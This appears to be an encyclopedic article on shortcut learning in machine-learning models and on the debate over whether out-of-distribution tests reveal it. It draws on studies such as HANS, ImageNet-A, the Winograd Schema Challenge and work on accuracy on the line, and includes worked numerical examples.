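# Detecting Shortcut Learning with Out-of-Distribution Tests: The Proposal and Its Critics

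## What shortcuts are and why ordinary test sets miss them

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers by relying on something that merely accompanies them in its data. For example, a model that seems to recognise cows may be responding to grass, because most photographs of cows show pasture, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers already knew such failures under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was taking cues from its questioners' faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought these cases together and recommended that tests on data unlike the training data become standard. Critics have since disputed how well those tests find shortcuts.

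### What an ordinary test measures

The models discussed here learn from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the right answer. Developers usually split their examples at random into a training set and a test set. The learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit the training labels, and the developers then score the model on the test set, which was not used in training. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

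Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the resulting score supports. Write f for the model and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The score is the average penalty over the n test examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and it estimates R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty the model would incur on an endless supply of new examples from the same source. The estimate is sound under three conditions: the test examples had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. "Distribution" here means the source of the examples, with the frequency at which it yields each combination of input and label. Statisticians abbreviate the condition about independent draws as "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed".

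An in-distribution (ID) test uses unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, a difference called a distribution shift. Randomly splitting a dataset almost automatically yields an ID test, which is one reason ID tests are popular. The three conditions do not concern how the model arrives at its answers, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any wider claim, such as that the model can classify images in general, needs further assumptions that the score does not justify.

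### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy example. They trained a small, three-layer, fully connected neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The ID test set kept this arrangement, and the network classified the new pictures easily. When it was tested on pictures in which position no longer correlated with class, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had relied on the object's position and, as far as the test can show, on nothing else.

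At least three rules would have done well on the training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the paper's authors, argues that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect the network to use shape rather than location. In this case the network's design led it to use location. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

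Geirhos and colleagues use the example to derive four groups of decision rules, each a subset of the one before it. A decision rule is the relation between input and answer that a model implements.

| Group | What a rule must do to belong | A rule that gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel (moons contain them too) |
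| Training solutions | Fit the training set | Memorise each training picture |
| ID test solutions | Also pass the ID test | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended solution | Also behave as intended on OOD tests | Go by shape |

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data (the in-distribution, or ID, test) but fails when an incidental pattern in the data changes. It differs from the intended solution, which is the rule the task's designers want the model to learn.

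However, whether a rule fails an OOD test depends on which regularity the tester changes. Randomising the size of the objects defeats a rule that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on location. So passing one OOD test is not enough to place a rule in the innermost group.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts by the features a model uses instead of by the tests it fails. If a feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, any link between it and the label is a spurious correlation, even if the two coincide in every example. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a link. The two definitions usually identify the same models. They differ when a model relies on grass to find cows and the OOD test also shows cows on grass, because the model is using a shortcut that the test does not expose.

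The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations, using the task of sorting pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Some correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear more often in front of water. Others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the signature, but a larger random sample of bird photographs will still reproduce the link between water and waterbirds.

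### Why an ID test cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution

If two rules give the same answer on every input that a source can produce, they get the same examples wrong in any test set from that source, and their expected errors are equal. This is true of the shape rule and the location rule. They disagree only on pictures with a star in the top left or bottom right, or a moon in the top right or bottom left, and the source never produces such pictures. A larger test set from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the error but still can't distinguish the two rules.

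In real data, some cows do stand on beaches, so an ID test usually contains a few examples on which the rules disagree. These examples may have little effect on the scores. If the background agrees with the label in 95 percent of pictures, a model that uses only the background scores 95 percent and outranks a model that uses only the animal and scores 93 percent.

Sometimes a model scores higher on the ID test by using the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the rest of the image does not show. If so, the best possible predictor on such data has to use the ink, even though it would be missing wherever the model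 was supposed to help with the diagnosis.

D'Amour and colleagues mainly address the opposite case, where training may not find the intended solution even though it would score as well as any other. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with near-equal ID scores. To see how much such models can differ, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in a training run. On the ordinary test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's ID score was a poor predictor of how well it did on the pixelated images.

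Pixelation degrades the image without removing any particular incidental cue, so this experiment shows that classifiers with similar ID scores can behave differently on other data, but not that they had learned different shortcuts. The same researchers' experiment with language models is better evidence of that. They made 100 versions of the language model BERT by training it from scratch five times and then adapting each result to a task 20 times, with different random seeds throughout. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and all the versions' ratings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much more similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", repeated this for other professions, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation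 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Models that were almost indistinguishable on the ID test therefore differed widely in how far they relied on gender, which is irrelevant to the task.

### Three ways the data can change

The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means only that something differs between training and test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and error, where changing the starting position, the sensors, the environment's response or the reward can produce an OOD test. Three kinds of change matter most for detecting shortcuts.

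Some out-of-distribution tests use inputs that look different from the training data. For example, a model that learned to recognise animals and objects from photographs may be tested on cartoons of them. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term diversity shift for this kind of change, in which the test contains features that were absent from the training data. Its examples include PACS, a dataset that combines photographs with stylised images. Images from a new hospital or a new wildlife camera are more everyday examples.

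Some out-of-distribution (OOD) tests change the link between an incidental feature and the label, which Ye and colleagues call correlation shift. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour correlates strongly with the label in the training data, and the correlation reverses in the test data. Red and green both occur in training, so nothing in the test looks new. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this kind of test to robots that follow verbal instructions. During training, each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue. The in-distribution trials keep these pairings, and the OOD trials cross them, so that the cue points to one task and the instruction to another. The paper also reports a shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task, to distinguish reliance on the cue from clumsiness.

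Ye and colleagues give both shifts a measure between 0 and 1. Let z be a feature with no causal bearing on the label y, and let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test data. Diversity shift adds up the differences over the values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both, and compares what each value implies about the label:

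D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, with the sum running over the labels y.

Suppose a training set and a test set both contain digits with two possible labels, and half the digits in each set are red and half are green. If 90 percent of red digits have the first label in training but only 10 percent do in the test, and the reverse is true for green digits, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.8. The measured shift does not always match how similar two datasets look. ImageNet-V2, a later test set for ImageNet, looks virtually the same as the original, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

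Sometimes every group in the test data also appears in the training data, but in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, calls this subpopulation shift. One of its models, which identifies land use from satellite images, is right 55.3 percent of the time for the Americas and 32.8 percent for Africa. On a test set drawn half from each region, it would score about 44 percent. A larger share of African images would lower that score, even if the model and the appearance of each region's images stayed the same.

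These kinds overlap. For example, waterbirds on land are a small group in most collections of bird photographs, so a tester who raises their share changes the mix of groups and also weakens the link between background and label.

### Who decides what was intended

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Almost everyone would choose shape for the stars and moons, but the right feature for the birds depends on the purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious. The intended solution cannot always be to imitate people, since in medicine developers may want a model that improves on human judgement.

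Statistics has a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that did. More common reasons for objecting to a correlation were that it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or would not be used by a human (53), with some papers giving several reasons. The causal definition also does not always suit machine learning, because a correlation that is not causal can still help a model predict. The brightness of the night sky does not cause the tides, but both depend on the moon, so a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

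Different reasons for objecting to a shortcut can lead to different verdicts on a model, even in a clear-cut case. Bell and Wang discuss a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, whose position varied between hospitals. One can object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the rule fails at a new hospital, that no physician would diagnose this way, or that patients could be harmed. An evaluator who objects only to the failure at a new hospital would be satisfied by a model that works at every hospital in the test, whatever features it uses. Bell and Wang add that researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify to which data, though no rule can generalise to all possible data.

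Cases are harder to judge when a feature is partly relevant. A patient's age affects the probability of many diseases, so a diagnostic model that ignored it would lose useful information. But a model can also rely on age so heavily that it makes too little use of the scan, and someone has to decide how much reliance is too much.

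## The 2020 proposal to make out-of-distribution tests standard

Designers who have decided which solution they intend can look for data on which that solution and a suspected shortcut give different answers. Some researchers had built such datasets before 2020. That year, Geirhos and colleagues recommended that everyone routinely test on them, and described what makes a good test.

### Forerunners

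In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros drew attention to dataset bias in computer vision by training object recognisers on one collection of photographs and testing them on others, where the recognisers usually did worse. Another forerunner, in language research, is HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Many models learn the task from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. But the rule fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor",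 where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 pairs for this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer on half of these pairs.

BERT, the best of four models trained on MNLI, scored 84.1 percent on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four answered "entailment" almost every time. They mostly scored below 10 percent on the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, although random guessing would have scored 50 percent.

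HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76 percent on a sample of it, compared with 92 percent on MNLI in an earlier study. However, they did about equally well on examples where the rules work (75 percent) and where they fail (77 percent), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models made almost all their errors where the rules fail. McCoy and colleagues concluded that evaluators need test data that differ from the training distribution. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues made the same argument for all of machine learning.

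### The argument

The 2020 proposal starts from the premise that a dataset is only a proxy for an ability. Reproducing ImageNet's labels is not useful in itself, and a lookup table could do it. The score matters only as a sign of object recognition, but earlier experiments suggested that networks could earn much of it by detecting small patches of texture.

A high score therefore needs cautious interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell. Psychologists have a rule, Morgan's Canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The machine learning version is not to credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately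 explains its result. The model may still have the ability, but the score is not enough to establish it.

The proposal's next argument is an analogy with exams. If a history exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, a student who has memorised the chapter may beat one who understands the period, and has no reason to study differently next time. Education research suggests that essay questions discourage this kind of memorisation. The analogy is imperfect because students can prepare for the exam they expect, whereas a trained network does not change when a new test is announced. The incentive acts on developers, who choose designs and training data partly by their models' scores. They can also tune a model to an OOD test, as happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images.

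Data in real applications rarely resembles the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues say that in-distribution scores can give "a false sense of security".

They concluded that OOD tests must become "the rule rather than the exception". They also hoped that researchers would find a "sufficiently simple and effective test procedure" to replace ID testing as the standard way to benchmark models. They listed promising tests and gave three conditions for designing more, but did not claim to have found such a procedure.

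### Three conditions for a good test

The first condition is a clear distribution shift, though people need not be able to see it. A tester can check for a shift by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The second is a well-defined intended solution. White noise fails this condition because there is no right answer to what it shows, even though it differs from the photographs a model learned from. The third is that most current models do badly on the test, because most conceivable OOD tests are uninteresting and researchers have limited time.

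Even the first condition can fail in practice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark for sorting documents into categories such as letter, budget and résumé. The budget category contained receipts, and the résumé category contained business cards. Other researchers had used both kinds of document to test models trained on the benchmark, believing them to be outside the training distribution. They could not have known otherwise, because the benchmark's creators had not published definitions of the categories.

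None of the three conditions mentions a shortcut. Suppose a tester collects photographs so dark that most models fail on them, although people can still make out the objects. The photographs would meet all three conditions, but the failures would not show which features the models had relied on.

### The tests on the list

Geirhos and colleagues list eight kinds of test, which differ in whether the tester has a particular feature in mind.

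| Kind of test | Example | Feature the tester has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | A photograph with changes too small for people to see, which make a model change its answer | None; the search looks for whatever changes the answer |
| Removed shortcuts | Arguments in which the word "not" no longer points to the right answer | Cue words |
| Conflicting cues | A picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant | Texture |
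| Hard natural images | ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that existing classifiers got wrong | None |
| Corruptions | ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, to ordinary test images | None |
| Controlled photographs | ObjectNet, whose makers varied how and where they photographed each kind of object | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| New domains | PACS, on which a model trained on photographs may have to recognise cartoons | None |
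| Planted shortcuts | Training images in which an added pixel reveals the class, and test images without it | The added pixel |

Tests that target a known feature can give strong evidence. The removed-shortcut example comes from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019). In the paper's task, a model receives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

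BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But the data contained cues to the right answer. In 64 percent of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and choosing that one was right 61 percent of the time. When BERT saw only the assumptions, without the argument, its best run still reached 71 percent. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that cue words in the assumptions favoured neither answer. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent and its median to about 50, which is chance. Together, the two results indicate that cues in the assumptions were enough for most of the original score, and that BERT had no other way to find the right answer.

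Planted shortcuts give testers even more control, because they know exactly what they added. These tests measure how readily a type of network picks up an available shortcut, but they do not show which shortcuts a model has learned from ordinary data.

### Difficulty is not evidence of a shortcut

ImageNet-A shows what can happen when testers select for difficulty instead. To build the dataset for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every one that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised. They then chose clear pictures by hand from what was left. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 were included in the dataset. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, correctly classified only about 2 percent of the final 7,500 photographs.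 The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent.

The filter was meant to remove photographs that a model could classify by a simple spurious cue. It also removes photographs that ResNet-50 recognised in the intended way, and keeps those it misclassified for any reason. Among the candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues found some errors that suggest shortcuts, such as associating shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders. Others look more like a concept applied too broadly, as when classifiers labelled bicycles and circles as tricycles.

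Accuracy also depends on how the object is framed. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged the ImageNet-A photographs and cropped them to the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09 to 14.58 percent. Many of the objects may have been too small in the original frame. Cropping also removes background, so part of the gain could come from losing a misleading cue, and the score does not show how much each change contributed. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model might improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

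In language research, selecting for difficulty can also undermine the second condition, that the test has a well-defined intended solution. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the easy items from four test sets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45 percent on the items left after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items, and a model's "error" on such an item may be a reasonable reading of the sentence.

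Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that current models fail on is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up of its own mistakes. If a test contains only the mistakes of one reference model, a new model can score higher than the reference model by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many overall.

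Bowman and Dahl would keep in-distribution tests but improve them with broader coverage, more reliable labels, more or harder examples, and measures that discourage harmful social bias. They also want test data so free of artefacts that no system can approach human scores without the intended skills. That last requirement brings back the original problem, because designers would have to find the shortcuts before they could remove them. Their objection to out-of-distribution tests is strong against ImageNet-A but much weaker against HANS, which uses sentences chosen to contradict a stated rule. They accept that expert-written sets can help diagnose particular failures, but do not want such sets to become the general measure of progress.

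### How a test expires

A test that most models fail today may not stay difficult. Geirhos and colleagues expected benchmarks to change along with models, and gave the Winograd Schema Challenge as an example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Hector Levesque proposed it as a test of common sense, built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Any cue that doesn't depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right exactly half the time.

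At a competition in 2016, the best system scored 58 percent on a preliminary round of similar pronoun problems. In November 2019, a model scored 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. By then, researchers had found that simple word associations could solve 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association points to the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. But those 37 sentences account for little of the score, because even if the model got all of them right, it must also have solved about 209 of the other 236, or 89 percent.

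Kocijan and colleagues report three further explanations from other researchers: lenient scoring, subtler artefacts, and knowledge leaked from the huge training texts. When those researchers corrected for all three, scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the sentences is not a substitute for commonsense reasoning.

A larger successor, WinoGrande, used an algorithm to filter out items with exploitable cues. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded its sentences, and all ten models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78 to 70 percent. Memorised test items seemed to explain little of the models' performance. But the rewording moved the blank to the end of each sentence, which changed how the researchers computed a model's answer, so some of the drop may come from the scoring.

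A test therefore no longer meets the third condition once most models pass it, whether they have learned the intended solution or found a new shortcut. But a test that the newest models pass can still expose a shortcut in an older or smaller one.

### How far the practice has spread

By 2022, OOD tests were an established method in research on language models. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, presented them as an alternative to ID tests, with HANS as an example. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, called them "decisively the most popular method for evaluating generalization of language models". This is a judgement rather than a count, and it covers only research that aims to measure generalisation. They also found that some popular OOD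 datasets are worse than an ID test at revealing reliance on shortcuts.

Recent studies still report HANS results alongside MNLI results. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses MNLI to measure general performance and HANS to look for shortcuts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7 percent of HANS items, although that is correct for only half of them. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6 percent on MNLI and 52.4 percent on HANS, so the gap that McCoy and colleagues found persists for that model. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a similar imbalance, scoring 98.9 percent on HANS items where the answer is "entailment" and 42.3 percent on the rest.

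These studies use an OOD test in addition to the ID test. The researchers were studying robustness or language understanding, so they had a particular reason to use HANS, and their choice provides little evidence of how developers evaluate models in general.

Other areas still rely on single datasets. According to Štefánik and colleagues, most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are still trained on one dataset, SQuAD, despite its known blind spots. For those models, SQuAD's test set is an ID test. In document classification, OOD test sets for RVL-CDIP appeared in 2022, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* counts only three other studies since then that tested RVL-CDIP classifiers out of distribution.

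Evaluators sometimes cannot tell whether they are testing a model on familiar or unfamiliar data. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of publicly shared models, found that most of the models' authors had not reported their training data, so the researchers could not reliably separate the two kinds of test.

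## Which changes in the data can reveal a shortcut

Test data that differ from the training data can reveal a suspected shortcut only if the difference makes the shortcut less reliable, and by enough to lower the scores of models that use it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about pictures and can go by either of two features. The intended feature gives the right answer 75 percent of the time in every dataset. The shortcut gives the right answer 90 percent of the time in the training data and the ID test, and a share q of the time in the OOD test. The model follows the shortcut on a random fraction p of the pictures and the intended feature on the rest. Its expected scores are

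ID accuracy = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.90p = 0.75 + 0.15p

OOD accuracy = 0.75(1 − p) + qp = 0.75 + (q − 0.75)p.

Here are the scores, in percent, for three possible OOD tests:

| Reliance on the shortcut | ID test | OOD test, q = 0.85 | OOD test, q = 0.5 | OOD test, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Half the pictures (p = 0.5) | 82.5 | 80 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Every picture (p = 1) | 90 | 85 | 50 | 10 |

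All three tests are out-of-distribution because the link between shortcut and label differs from the training data. But when q is 0.85, the model that uses only the shortcut beats the model that uses only the intended feature by 10 points. An evaluator might notice that the shortcut model scores 5 points below its ID score, but a developer who picks the model with the best OOD score would still choose it.

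The test penalises the shortcut only when q is below 0.75, where the shortcut is less reliable than the intended feature. The link therefore doesn't have to reverse. At q = 0.5, the shortcut is no better than chance, and a model that relies on it entirely already scores 25 points lower than one that follows the intended rule. The threshold depends on how reliable the intended feature is. If that feature were right only 60 percent of the time, a test with q = 0.7 would still reward the shortcut.

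Colored MNIST, the set of digits whose colour goes with the label, behaves much like the example. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images. Colour and label agree strongly in two of them, labelled +90 and +80 percent, and the relationship is reversed in the third, labelled −90 percent. The paper reports that the baseline training methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups and did badly on the third, so a test on the +80 percent group alone would not have revealed the problem. Adding a group labelled +70 percent to the training data left the worst score far from the median, but adding one labelled −80 percent, where the relationship was also reversed, brought the two scores much closer.

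*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with photographs of buses and trucks, both of which are mostly white in common datasets. The experiment involved training on four datasets with different degrees of colour bias and then testing on data without it. When the link between colour and label rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks on the biased data rose by 4.2 percent, while the detection score for trucks on the unbiased data fell by 21 percent. Accuracy and detection score are different measures, so the sizes of the two changes are not directly comparable, but the changes go in opposite directions, as in the example when q is 0.5.

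### Accuracy on the line

Eliminating p from the two formulas gives

OOD accuracy = 0.75 + ((q − 0.75) / 0.15) × (ID accuracy − 0.75).

If several models differ only in how much they rely on the shortcut, plotting their OOD scores against their ID scores gives a straight line. When q is 0.85, the line rises, and the OOD score increases by two-thirds of a point for each point gained on the ID test. When q is 0.5, the line slopes down, and the OOD score falls by one and two-thirds points for each ID point gained. Researchers can therefore plot the two scores for many models and look for a falling line, as a sign that models are improving on the ID test by learning something that hurts their performance on other data.

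For some years, plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy mostly showed rising lines, meaning that models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found it on variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite and wildlife images, and on a synthetic task of estimating the pose of objects. It held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

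The line is straight only after a change of scale. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the formal definition: for some slope a and some small tolerance ε, every model f satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns accuracies of 50, about 84 and about 98 percent into 0, 1 and 2, which spreads out the high scores. If a is positive, the line rises, but models may still do worse on the new data. Every model could, for example, lose 20 points while the ranking stays the same.

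Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which models look for tumours. On the wildlife images, *Accuracy on the Line* shows two lines, one for models first trained on ImageNet and one for models trained only on the wildlife data. To predict a model's OOD score from its ID score, an evaluator therefore also needs to know how the model was trained.

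According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, researchers have often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations, those that raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, are uncommon in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) seemed to support this view, since it found that ordinary training matched methods designed for unfamiliar data. But in the worked example with q at 0.85, the line rises even though every gain in ID accuracy comes from the shortcut. A rising line is therefore equally compatible with models that use no shortcuts and models that use shortcuts the test data leave mostly intact.

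### Misspecified benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the second explanation is usually right. The benchmarks they study are supposed to measure robustness to spurious correlations. But if a benchmark's shift doesn't make those correlations harmful, models that exploit every correlation in the training data will do well on it. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. They also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

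*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states one such condition in words. The non-causal correlations must either reverse in the OOD data or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio there. A reversal would expose a shortcut because the feature would then point to the wrong label. It is less obvious why a reduced signal-to-noise ratio would do so, since the feature still correlates with the label in the same direction.

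A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows how it works. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model sees an intended feature u = y + noise and a spurious feature v = y + noise, where the two noises are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best rule for the training data adds u and v and answers with the sign of the sum. It is right with probability Φ(2/√2), about 92 percent, whereas u alone is right 84 percent of the time. Now suppose that in the test data v = sy + noise, with the noise having standard deviation t. The sum is then right with probability

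Φ((1 + s) / √(1 + t²)),

and u alone does better whenever 1 + s is less than √(1 + t²). If the noise stays the same, that happens once s drops below about 0.41. If instead the signal stays the same, it happens once t exceeds about 1.73. In neither case has the correlation changed sign. The model loses because it gives v as much weight as it deserved in training, and v no longer deserves it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for this purpose. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the audit drew on two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers also examined Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations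 are a concern in text as well.

In Terra Incognita, a DomainBed dataset of wildlife photographs, models are trained on images from cameras at three locations and tested on images from a fourth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between ID and OOD accuracy across their models, even though a model that had learned the look of the three training locations might be expected to do worse at the fourth. They found a correlation of 0.86 for chest X-rays when the test images came from a hospital system that supplied no training data. By the audit's criterion, neither test as a whole penalises reliance on spurious features, although both contain subsets of images on which the correlation is negative.

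The resulting advice is to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI also recommends against averaging results across datasets, since averages can hide important variation, and against choosing models by evaluations that don't reflect the intended use. For new benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the data without any action by the researchers. Such an event can break a link in real data that had been stable for years.

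The first recommendation needs some care. Accuracy on the line disappears if a benchmark meets the conditions, but it can also disappear for other reasons. A shift so severe that all models fail would destroy the correlation, as would a test with mostly wrong labels, and neither would be evidence about shortcuts.

A rising line can also come from the choice of models. Suppose that in the worked example with q at 0.1, the harshest test, every model follows the shortcut on exactly half the pictures, and the models differ only in how well they use the intended feature. A model that is right 65 percent of the time when it uses that feature scores 77.5 percent on the ID test and 37.5 percent on the OOD test. A model that is right 75 percent of the time scores 82.5 and 42.5 percent. ID and OOD scores rise together, even though the test penalises the shortcut severely. To find out whether a test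 penalises a shortcut, an evaluator has to include models that rely on it to different degrees.

### Inverse correlations in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies missed falling lines for this kind of reason. They were partly responding to a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned image models on various datasets and found several patterns, including a rising line, but reported no case of more accurate models overfitting to spurious features. Teney and colleagues add the falling line to these patterns and interpret them as follows.

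| Pattern when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and improving on one test improves the other |
| Vertical line | Training leaves open which features to use, so models with similar ID scores differ on the OOD test |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing learned in training carries over |
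| No clear trend | Training leaves the choice of features open, and the task is hard enough that ID scores vary too |
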